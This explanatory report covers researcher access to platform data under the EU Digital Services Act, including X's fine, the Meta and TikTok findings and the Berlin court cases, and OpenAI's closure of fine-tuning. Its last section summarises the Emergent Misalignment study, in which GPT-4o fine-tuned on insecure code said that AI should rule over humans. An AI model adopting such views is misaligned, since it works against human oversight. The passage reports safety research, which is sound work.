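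It is too early to say whether the plan has improved access, because X's deadline had not passed in early December 2026. Seiling's project collects researchers' correspondence with platforms. Samuel reports that by July 2026, before the plan, X had not given direct access to any applicant in the project's records. This is compatible with the 4.7% acceptance rate, at which a group of 20 applications would have about a 38% chance of containing no approvals. Researchers also chose whether to share their emails, and those whom X had rejected may have been more willing to do so.

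The fine itself was probably not much of a threat. It was about $141 million, or roughly 0.03% of the $490 billion that X's owner, Elon Musk, was worth at the time, according to figures in The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine*. X does not publish its revenue, so outsiders can't tell how close the fine came to the limit of 6% of revenue. Samuel thinks X may have offered its plan mainly to avoid daily penalties, which would keep growing as long as it refused.

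### Objections from X and from Washington

X, its parent company and Musk appealed the fine to the EU's General Court on February 16, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and said the Commission had made grave procedural errors and violated its right to defend itself. The Commission said it would defend its decision in court. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has since said it will join the case on Musk's side. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to take part, because a ruling could change what every platform owes researchers.

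During the investigation, X had also defended its rejections on the merits. It argued that research on EU risks meant research on how X's systems work, not on how people misuse the platform. The Commission replied that the Act covers both. X also said data protection prevented it from admitting researchers outside the EU. The Commission replied that Article 40(12) does not restrict access to researchers in the EU, and that X itself must comply with EU privacy law when it sends data abroad.

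X's privacy argument is weak because the data it offered researchers matched what any customer could buy through its Pro plan. Data that is safe to sell to any customer can't be too sensitive to share with a researcher whose security measures X has checked.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee raised a different objection when they published the decision on January 28, 2026. They said they had obtained it under subpoena and called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision". A committee report also claimed that the Commission wanted X's "coveted" internal data. Marsh and Seiling reply that the Commission must publish a version of such decisions anyway, and that this one covers only data already visible on X.

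The censorship charge does not fit this decision well, since none of the three breaches was a failure to remove posts. Article 40(12) gives researchers only data, with no power to make X delete anything. A critic could still say that research on disinformation leads to demands for removal later, and X's lawyers argued in Berlin that one project was a way to interfere with an election.

The US pressure has also reached individual researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the committee published documents naming disinformation researchers in Europe, and that the United States has imposed sanctions on some people and organizations involved in enforcing the Act. Some researchers may decide not to apply for data if they could lose a US visa or draw attention from Congress by doing so, and fining X would not remove that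 risk.

Despite this pressure, the Commission has continued to enforce the Act. On December 3, 2026, it issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. For now, the appeal threatens researchers' access more immediately than any change to the wording of Article 40(12). The General Court could narrow the duty by reinterpreting the existing text, without a vote by EU lawmakers.

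### The findings against Meta and TikTok

On October 24, 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Their application procedures and tools were so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Act requires platforms to be open to scrutiny.

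Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its data access tools to comply. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, TikTok said that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law, and it asked regulators to explain how to follow both that law and the DSA. TikTok has a better case than X did, because a platform that removes a safeguard could face a complaint from a privacy regulator. But its argument about sharing data safely doesn't explain why a browser should receive nearly six times as many data fields as an approved researcher.

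On November 30, 2026, the Commission settled part of the Meta case by making Meta's commitments binding. The commitments address two of the October 2025 findings, on reporting illegal content and on appealing moderation decisions. For example, users will be able to reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers.

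The Commission may have dropped the finding on research access, or it may still be working on it. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the Commission also adopted two "closing decisions" that day because the conditions for continuing those parts of the investigation were not met. The newspaper does not name the subjects of these decisions. It lists several parts of the investigation that continue, and researcher access is not among them, though the list may be incomplete.

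If the Commission dropped the finding, improvements to the Meta Content Library could be one reason. Meta's latest cut to the follower threshold for personal Instagram accounts came weeks after the findings. The timing suggests the Commission's pressure contributed to the cut, although Meta had already lowered the threshold twice in 2024.

The Brussels Times lists election monitoring among the continuing parts of the case. The Commission's April 2024 complaint about the retirement of CrowdTangle has therefore been open for 31 months.

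The TikTok case has also moved slowly on researcher access. A later summary of the proceedings by the law firm Matheson, *EU Commission finds platforms' addictive design breaches DSA*, still describes the 2025 finding as preliminary.

### Researchers go to court in Berlin

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, tried to enforce Article 40(12) itself. In April 2024 it asked X for public data on political debate before elections in EU countries. X kept asking questions without deciding. In January 2025 DRI filed a second request, about the coming German federal election, and gave X a week to answer. When X again did not decide, DRI went to the Berlin Regional Court with the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a nonprofit that brings test cases.

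On February 6, 2025, the court ordered X to hand over the data, without first hearing X's side. X objected and asked for the judge's removal because the judge had spent three months of his legal training at GFF. The court replaced him. After a hearing in May, it lifted the order, finding that DRI had waited too long to claim the matter was urgent, and made DRI and GFF pay the costs. By then the election was over and DRI had received no data, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. But the court accepted that DRI could rely on the Act and sue in Germany.

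Alvarado Rincón and colleagues explain that German courts usually expect someone who wants an urgent order to apply within one or two months of learning about the problem. X's repeated questions had therefore helped it by delaying access and making DRI look slow. For its next project, on Hungary's election of April 12, 2026, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

A different judge at the same court then ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction. EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it has its European seat. X's is in Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive. DRI appealed, and on February 17, 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal treated X's refusal as a tort, a wrongful act that causes harm. The EU rules make an exception for torts, so DRI could bring its claim in Germany.

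The court then ordered X to give DRI access through its API until June 30, without limits on the amount of data. The order took effect immediately, 54 days before the election. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals could count as researchers and that DRI was an activist group with political aims. It also found DRI's data protection plan adequate and its request proportionate, because the request covered only public data from the three months before and after the vote.

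Musk responded on X: "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." According to The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, DRI wanted figures such as the reach of posts about the election. An algorithm's code doesn't contain those figures.

The ruling shows that a researcher can sometimes get an order before the event under study is over. Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, writes in *Data access under the DSA* that the judgment is final and gives researchers an individual right that they can enforce in Germany. But other German courts don't have to follow the judgment, and Peers writes that case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act themselves. The order also left open what a researcher can do if the data arrives late, incomplete or inaccurate.

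Few researchers could copy DRI's approach. DRI had an income of almost €6.7 million in 2023, help from GFF and a commercial law firm, and an election date to prove urgency. A doctoral student studying how vaccine rumors spread over several years would find it much harder to show that the case can't wait for an ordinary lawsuit.

### What researchers had in the meantime

The table shows how long the Commission's case against X has taken.

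| Date | Step | Time since the investigation opened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Investigation opens | None |
| July 2024 | Preliminary findings | 7 months |
| December 2025 | Fine | 24 months |
| July 2026 | Commission accepts X's plan | 31 months |
| January 2027 | X's deadline to carry out the plan | 37 months |

A student who began a three-year doctorate when the investigation opened would have finished before X's deadline. During that time, a researcher X had rejected could pay for one of its plans, sue, study another platform or scrape X without permission.

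Scraping was a legal risk as well as a technical problem. A US federal judge dismissed X's 2023 suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal judge dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's lawsuit against nonprofit researchers*. But a small research team can't easily afford to defend even a lawsuit it wins.

The Commission's decision reduces this risk in the EU. On Marsh and Seiling's reading, researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40(12) may scrape public data without asking X first, because waiting for permission could cause undue delay. If X blocks them, they would have to prove that they qualify and ask it to lift the block. Researchers with the skills to scrape may benefit from this sooner than from X's new application process. Scraping would also let them check the official data for gaps, as Bekavac and Palmieri did with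 Instagram and TikTok. However, X has promised to stop forbidding scraping in its terms, but not to stop blocking it.

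## Has the EU route to internal platform data given researchers anything yet?

By mid-September 2026, almost four years after the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, no researcher had obtained internal platform data through Article 40(4). Researchers could first use the procedure in late October 2025, and they filed 49 applications in just under seven months. No regulator appears to have sent a platform a formal request yet, so nobody knows how platforms will respond to one.

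### From application to data

Article 40(4) covers data that platforms don't display to the public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the detailed rules and gives examples of this data, including records of which content individual users saw, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. A researcher would need data of this kind to find out whether an algorithm favored one candidate's videos.

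Researchers apply through a single EU portal, either to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The researcher's coordinator gives an initial opinion, but only the platform's coordinator can approve the application. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions. It expects many applications, so it encourages EU researchers to apply through their home coordinator, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

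Applicants must meet seven criteria, most of which also apply to requests for public data. The main extra requirements are to belong to a research organization and to make the results available for free.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that describes the data, sets the conditions of access and gives start and end dates. The platform must comply or ask for an amendment on limited grounds, for example that it doesn't have the data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission's guide for researchers, says that commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify stricter security.

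If the coordinator rejects a platform's proposed amendment, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline mediation, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator where the platform has its EU base | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
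| Rule on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Both | 40 working days |

An application that went through every step and used all the time allowed would take about 33 weeks. An extension would add to that, and a lawsuit could too, since the delegated act lets either side go to court at any point during mediation.

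Researchers whose applications are approved would have better terms than many voluntary programs offer. Unless the reasoned request provides for it, a platform can't require them to delete or refresh data, or bar them from using standard software, if that would hinder the research. The platform must also supply documentation such as codebooks, which explain what each field in a dataset means.

The Law Reform Commission's updated text of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* includes a 2024 amendment under which a platform "shall provide access" once the regulator has issued a reasoned request. Under the same text, a researcher whom the regulator turns down has 14 days to ask for a review.

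### Three years before the first application

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, and it became fully applicable in February 2024. The Commission had planned to adopt the delegated act in the first quarter of 2024 but did not publish a draft until October 2024 or the final version until July 2025. The delegated act took effect on October 29, 2025.

*Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) describes an attempt to use Article 40(4) without waiting for these rules. Between March and June 2024, the researchers sent a request to the coordinator in each of the 27 member states, asking for data on how platforms moderate illegal content. Six requests concerned platforms based in six different countries, including YouTube in Ireland and Zalando in Germany. The other 21 concerned Wikipedia, which had no EU base at the time, so any coordinator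 could handle a request about it.

None of the 27 requests produced meaningful data. One authority replied that it could only accept requests in its national language. The experiment shows that coordinators were not ready in 2024, but not how well the current procedure works.

### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

No researcher had yet obtained access, according to a European Commission official quoted on May 20, 2026, in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The official added that national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start. Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features.

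There had still been no approval four months later. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a September 16 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to these notes, coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval.

By then, the regular deadline of 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications. Even for a researcher who applied on May 19, the day of the count, it fell around September 10, so every applicant should have received a decision or a notice of delay. The Commission has not published how many of the 49 ended in rejection, extension or withdrawal. Without those figures, it's hard to tell whether the applications were weak or the regulators were slow.

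### A rejected application from the Netherlands

The best-documented application, described in Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed*, came from two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The Commission had opened its own investigation of TikTok over election risks in December 2024.

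The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not supply reliably. It also asked for internal material: data on how users shared videos outside the app, content that users had reported, and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The researchers filed the application with the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán rejected it on February 19, 2026, about 80 working days later. In its view, the application failed five of the seven criteria:

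- The researchers had not proved that they qualified for vetted status.
- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They had not sufficiently justified the data and the period they asked for.
- They had not explained well enough what they would publish and how that would protect personal data.

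The first failure occurred because the researchers' proof of employment was not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish authority accepts. Both universities did employ them full time. The whole procedure also ran under Irish law, and the Dutch coordinator's opinion was not binding. The team had assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply because it had filed in the Netherlands.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, using data security plans that had satisfied research funders. They now think a university should treat such an application as its own legal filing and bring in its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also regret applying so early. Coimisiún na Meán published its guidance for applicants in February 2026, the same month it rejected their application.

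These researchers were unusually well prepared, as they had published on Article 40 and two of them had taken part in a pilot on how to implement it. If they failed five criteria, most first-time applicants would probably struggle too. But they were among the first to apply. Later applicants can read both the guidance and these researchers' account, and a translated employment contract would have fixed one of the five problems.

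Applicants will find it harder to justify the data they ask for, because they must show that it is necessary and proportionate but can't see what the platform holds. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) lists this among the obstacles that may limit Article 40's effectiveness.

Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, argue that regulators should accept broad requests, including requests for data on how a whole platform operated during a given period. A keyword search finds only what researchers already know to look for. If a campaign used coded hashtags instead of a candidate's name, a request for posts containing the name would miss it. But broader requests take in more information about people who have nothing to do with the study, which makes it harder to show that the requests are proportionate.

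Platforms are supposed to publish catalogs of the data they hold. According to Bruns, Weller called these catalogs underdeveloped and highly superficial so far.

### The dispute over what "data" means

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) studied how platforms have used this gap. She analyzed the catalogs that platforms began publishing in November 2025 and ten submissions to the Commission's consultation on the draft delegated act. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 services then subject to the duty.

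Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for instance by building software to record something they don't already track.

The catalogs differ just as much. Meta and Google mostly point to datasets and APIs they already offer. TikTok, Amazon and Temu mainly list numerical measures. Zalando, an online fashion store, offers the widest range, including tests of new features and documents on content moderation.

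Defining "data" as only numbers would exclude TikTok's enforcement guidelines, which are text and were part of what the Dutch team wanted. Annabell warns that such narrow definitions could sideline researchers in the humanities and social sciences who work with documents.

A narrow definition of "data" could also mean that researchers get little from the duty, even if every platform complies. Suppose a researcher asks how often a video platform recommended extreme dieting videos to users under 18. The platform stores every recommendation and every user's age, but it has never combined the two. If "data" means only datasets that already exist, the platform can truthfully say it doesn't have the data. The law then requires it to propose an alternative, which might be total views for each hashtag. If the coordinator accepts this, the platform has met its obligation even though the researcher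 still can't answer the question.

The delegated act contains some protection against this. The platform has to substantiate its claim that it lacks the data, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it. The preamble lists individual users' exposure to content as an example of what researchers may request, and adds that the catalogs should not limit applications. But a preamble only guides how courts and regulators interpret the rules and does not impose duties.

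Meta's objection is partly reasonable. A right of access to data doesn't obviously include a right to make a company start recording new data. But combining two existing sets of records uses only information the company already holds, so a coordinator could require that without requiring new recording. No coordinator has had to rule on the question, because no platform has received a request to dispute.

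### A slow mandate or a working voluntary tool?

One view is that a mandate that has delivered nothing in four years is worse than a voluntary tool that worked. Tech Policy Press' *In critical condition* describes the EU framework as surviving only on the hope that it may one day thrive. Existing CrowdTangle users could collect data until Meta closed the tool, 22 months after the EU adopted the Act.

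However, CrowdTangle offered only public posts. Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 US election is a closer comparison because it used internal data. That voluntary project led to published studies within three years, but only a small group of academics had access, and they worked within Meta's limits.

The other view is that the mandate is slow to start but no single company can end it. In *Finally, access*, Ohme and Seiling describe a move from precarious voluntary access toward a rights-based framework. A new owner of TikTok could not abolish Article 40(4) the way Twitter's new owner ended free API access.

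de Vreese and Tromble, in *Moving targets, moving politics*, go further and interpret the present friction as a sign that binding rules are starting to constrain platforms. They want the EU to enforce and monitor the system instead of redesigning it. Their argument fits the duty to share public data, where X resisted and then had to promise changes. It is less convincing for internal data. Platforms have lobbied for narrow definitions and published thin catalogs, but the Commission was late with the rules, and the coordinators have yet to approve an application. A law that was simply failing would cause much the same friction.

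A regulator can also delay access that the law requires a company to give. The US education statistics center left applications unprocessed for about 18 months despite its legal duty to researchers. Coimisiún na Meán has so far done better, giving the Dutch team a decision on time, with reasons. But it is responsible for most of the largest platforms, so a staff shortage could delay much of the research that Article 40(4) was meant to allow.

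For a researcher whose funding runs out in two or three years, a voluntary tool that supplies data now is more useful than Article 40(4). The legal route better suits a university that can wait and whose researchers need data that no company offers voluntarily. Even then, the researchers should have a version of the project that works without the internal data.

Other researchers will be able to learn from the first approval, because the coordinator has to publish an overview of each reasoned request on the portal and update it if the request changes. The overview will show what data the coordinator asked for and whether the platform got the request narrowed.

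## How durable has fine-tuning access at AI developers been?

Outsiders could fine-tune OpenAI's models for about five years, but they could rarely rely on any one model for that long. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will end new training jobs for existing customers on December 15. Models already fine-tuned from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's notice includes no exception for researchers. In May 2026, Google and Anthropic still offered fine-tuning to business customers through cloud services.

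### Services, research programs and private deals

The simplest way for a researcher to fine-tune a closed model is to buy the same service that businesses use. OpenAI calls its version self-serve because customers upload examples and start training without talking to anyone at the company. OpenAI commits to notice periods before it retires a model but has made no such commitment about the fine-tuning service, so it could stop accepting new customers without notice and not break its own policy.

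OpenAI has also run programs for researchers and made private arrangements, mostly with companies.

| Route | Example at OpenAI | What it promises about duration |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Self-serve fine-tuning | Notice before a model is retired, no minimum life for the service |
| Research credits | Researcher Access Program | Credits valid for 12 months |
| Research trial | Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program, 2024 | Early access until a wider release |
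| Private arrangement | Custom models, Pioneers Program | Whatever the contract says |

Researchers can apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program for up to $1,000 in credits to use the company's publicly available models. The *Researcher Access Program application* says OpenAI reviews requests every three months, and the *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says researchers who run out of credits must submit a new application. The program stopped taking applications for a time and reopened in February 2025. The credits lower the price of services already on sale, so they don't help a researcher use a service that OpenAI has closed.

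The 2024 program gave participants access to reinforcement fine-tuning before they could buy it. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI invited research institutions, universities and businesses to apply in December 2024, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Launches Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program on Day Two of Presentation Series* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils reinforcement fine-tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* describes a demonstration in which a small model, o1-mini, was trained this way and then beat the larger o1 at identifying genes.

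OpenAI's research program for reinforcement fine-tuning was mainly a product trial. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces o1-mini reinforcement fine-tuning alpha in Playground* reported that OpenAI would start with a limited group of testers and expected to open the feature more widely in the first quarter of 2025. OpenAI later sold reinforcement fine-tuning to ordinary customers on another small model, o4-mini. From then on, academic users depended on the same commercial decisions as other customers.

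Private arrangements offer deeper access but rarely involve outside research. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes two of them. OpenAI's staff helped SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, fine-tune GPT-4 for customer service, and built a model of US case law with Harvey, a legal software company. The later Pioneers Program offered companies fine-tuning for their top three uses, beginning with what OpenAI called "a handful of startups". A university could try to negotiate a similar deal, but it would have little to compare an offer with because the terms of these arrangements aren't public.

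### OpenAI's record from 2021 to 2026

OpenAI opened its first fine-tuning service in 2021 for its GPT-3 models. On August 22, 2023, it announced a new service and said that the old one would close on January 4, 2024. Every model that customers had fine-tuned through the old service would become unavailable the same day, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retired products. Researchers and other customers had four and a half months to train replacements, and they had to use different underlying models.

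The new service began with GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In April 2024, OpenAI said that thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, and that it expected most organizations would eventually have models customized to their business. OpenAI began closing the service two years later.

OpenAI set out three stages in a notice of May 7, 2026. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from the technology blog Digital Matters, reports that OpenAI has since moved the last stage to an earlier date.

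| Date | Who can no longer start new training | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never used fine-tuning | None |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days | Eight weeks |
| December 15, 2026, originally January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers | Eight months for the original date, less than a month for the new one |

The last change moved the cutoff 22 days earlier. On November 18, OpenAI still listed the cutoff as January 6, so a team relying on its public schedule had at most 27 days' warning of the earlier date. That is enough time for a few training runs, but a researcher who had planned them for the winter break would have missed the deadline.

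The July rule was harder on researchers than on businesses. A company that has built a fine-tuned model into its product runs it every day, but a research team may train several models in January, test them in February and spend the spring writing a paper. On July 2, such a team would have lost the right to train new models unless it had used one of its old ones since early May. A single query would apparently have been enough to keep that right, but the team would have had to read the notice in time.

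OpenAI narrowed eligibility in two steps before ending fine-tuning altogether. After the first step, anyone who had never used the service could no longer repeat a published experiment on it, even with the paper and its training examples.

### How a fine-tuned model ends

Access can also end when a developer retires the model that a customer fine-tuned. The fine-tuned version can't run without that underlying model, and the customer has no copy of either.

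This happened on October 23, 2026 to fine-tuned versions of six OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, and the older babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI had given six months' notice on April 22, two weeks before it announced the end of the fine-tuning service.

OpenAI had treated older fine-tuned models more generously. When it stopped accepting new training on babbage-002 and davinci-002 in October 2024, it said models already fine-tuned from them would not be affected, and those models kept running for almost two years. It had made the same promise in 2023 about models fine-tuned from an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. By 2026 the rule had changed, and fine-tuned models now shut down on the same schedule as their base model.

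OpenAI's page still shows the old promises beneath the new rules. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warns that a hurried reader could find the reassuring sentence and miss the entry that applies. The May notice is also confusing because it says fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI "deprecates" the underlying model. By the company's own definition, deprecation happens on the day of the announcement, but in practice fine-tuned models run until the shutdown date, usually months later.

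The next shutdown, on January 14, 2027, covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and all their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A researcher who fine-tunes a GPT-4.1 model just before the December 15 cutoff will have about 30 days to study it.

Customers can't move their training to a newer OpenAI model, because the company never opened the GPT-5 family to public fine-tuning. In October 2025 it said it was testing reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 privately with dozens of customers, ahead of a wider release. The wider release hadn't happened when OpenAI began winding down fine-tuning, and the company has said it won't add models during the wind-down. OpenAI recommends replacing a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano with the newer GPT-5.4 nano, without fine-tuning. That may suit a company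 that sorts customer emails, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to study what training does to a model.

Some developers may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after its shutdown date by renting dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. They have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI publishes no price or guarantee. It also doesn't say whether this option covers fine-tuned models.

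### How long a model stays available

Even without a formal wind-down, researchers can repeat an experiment only until the developer shuts down the model they used. The table gives the approximate life of seven model versions, from the release or version date to the shutdown. The Claude date comes from Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) and applies only to Anthropic's own API, because cloud companies that sell Claude set their own schedules.

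| Model version | Released | Shutdown | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | September 2024 | 15 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | October 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
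| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

Only GPT-4 lasted longer than a three-year project. Newer models seem to have shorter lives, partly because this table includes only retired models, so a model from 2025 can appear only if its developer retired it quickly. Including models from the same year that are still running would raise the average.

A researcher also needs to know which model is answering. Digital Matters reports that from December 1, 2026, Google is scheduled to redirect calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models. The redirect keeps companies' software working, but it could also change the model partway through an experiment without producing an error message, and the researcher might mistake the resulting difference for a finding.

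### Why OpenAI closed the service

OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less than they used to. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI also said that prompting, which means putting instructions or examples in the request, had become cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

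This is plausible for many businesses. If a company fine-tuned an older model to always answer in a certain format, a newer model may do the same with a one-line instruction. Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives, for sellers as well as buyers. Sawers wrote for the blog of Tessl, a company that sells some of those alternatives, so his article gives more space to this view than to unhappy customers.

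The reaction on OpenAI's developer forum was less favorable. One participant in the discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that users would no longer be able to experiment with machine learning at all. Another guessed that OpenAI wanted to free up computing power. OpenAI hasn't said so, although fine-tuning does require it to store and serve a large number of separate models, many with only one customer.

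OpenAI's reasoning doesn't cover safety research, whatever its merits for businesses. Researchers who fine-tune a model to study how training changes its behavior can't replace the training with a better prompt. They also made up a small part of the demand. In the simple model of why companies end voluntary access, OpenAI would have kept the service open for them only if it valued their work more than the cost of running the platform.

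The passages Sawers quotes from the email don't mention safety. OpenAI may have had security concerns too, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but there's no public evidence that those concerns led to the decision.

OpenAI still supports academics in general. In November 2026 it took applications for a program that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT, which can help them write code or check proofs but doesn't let them retrain the underlying model. OpenAI says the program is part of a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to support outside science. Applicants must be faculty or postdocs with a relevant publication in the past three years, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists seven eligible fields, from biology to physics. Computer science is on the list, so some AI safety researchers could qualify, but doctoral students and political scientists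 could not.

### The exception for Codex in 2023

OpenAI has made an exception for researchers before. Codex was a group of code-writing models that OpenAI offered for free during a test period. In March 2023, OpenAI told users it would shut Codex down within days. Its list of retired products dates the entry March 20 and the shutdown March 23.

Researchers protested at once. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, counted about a hundred papers that had used Codex. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, they argued that nobody could reproduce those results once the models were gone. OpenAI then agreed to let researchers keep using Codex through the Researcher Access Program.

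The exception doesn't seem to have lasted long. OpenAI lists a second shutdown date for the main Codex model, code-davinci-002, of January 4, 2024, which is also its shutdown date for the first fine-tuning service. If OpenAI kept to that date, the protest won researchers a little over nine more months of access. That was enough time to finish a paper or rerun an old test, but it didn't help anyone who wanted to check a Codex result in 2025.

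Keeping Codex available also required less of OpenAI than a fine-tuning exception would. OpenAI only had to keep running existing models for a limited group of users. With fine-tuning, it would have to maintain the training software and keep storing and running every new model that researchers made. Still, the episode shows that OpenAI could separate academic users from commercial ones when it wanted to, and that it had a program for doing so.

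### What other developers offer

OpenAI's closure didn't end all fine-tuning of closed models. In May 2026, according to Sawers, business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI developers, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a similar service. Either offer may have changed by December.

Anthropic has offered only narrow access to fine-tuning. When Amazon opened Claude to fine-tuning in 2024, customers could train only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation. Results from a small model may not hold for the much larger ones that most safety researchers worry about. Either Anthropic or Amazon could also end a researcher's access.

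Google has already closed one of its fine-tuning services. Developers could fine-tune a Gemini model through the company's simpler API, which didn't require a Google Cloud account set up for business use. In May 2025 Google retired the last model that supported this and didn't replace it. Google kept fine-tuning on Vertex AI, so researchers willing to move could continue, whereas OpenAI's customers have no equivalent service to move to.

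Open-weight models offer the most secure access for researchers who don't need a particular closed model. Sawers points out that OpenAI's decision doesn't affect them. Researchers often fine-tune these models with LoRA, which needs far less computing power than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights.

### Can researchers still repeat the experiments?

One of the best-known findings in AI safety depended on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior could make it behave badly in general.

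Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the 20% figure reflects questions that brought out the effect especially well.

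The researchers also trained comparison models. GPT-4o stayed well behaved when they trained it on secure code, and when they trained it on the same insecure code but the user in the examples had asked for it to teach a security class. The flawed code alone therefore couldn't explain the change. The apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter, and finding this out required training several versions of the same model.

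By early December 2026, few outsiders could repeat this experiment on GPT-4o. They would need an account that had remained active under the July rule, and they would have to begin before December 15. But a user in the forum discussion wrote after the May notice that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1. If that was correct, OpenAI had already stopped accepting new training on GPT-4o, and no one outside the company could repeat the experiment exactly.

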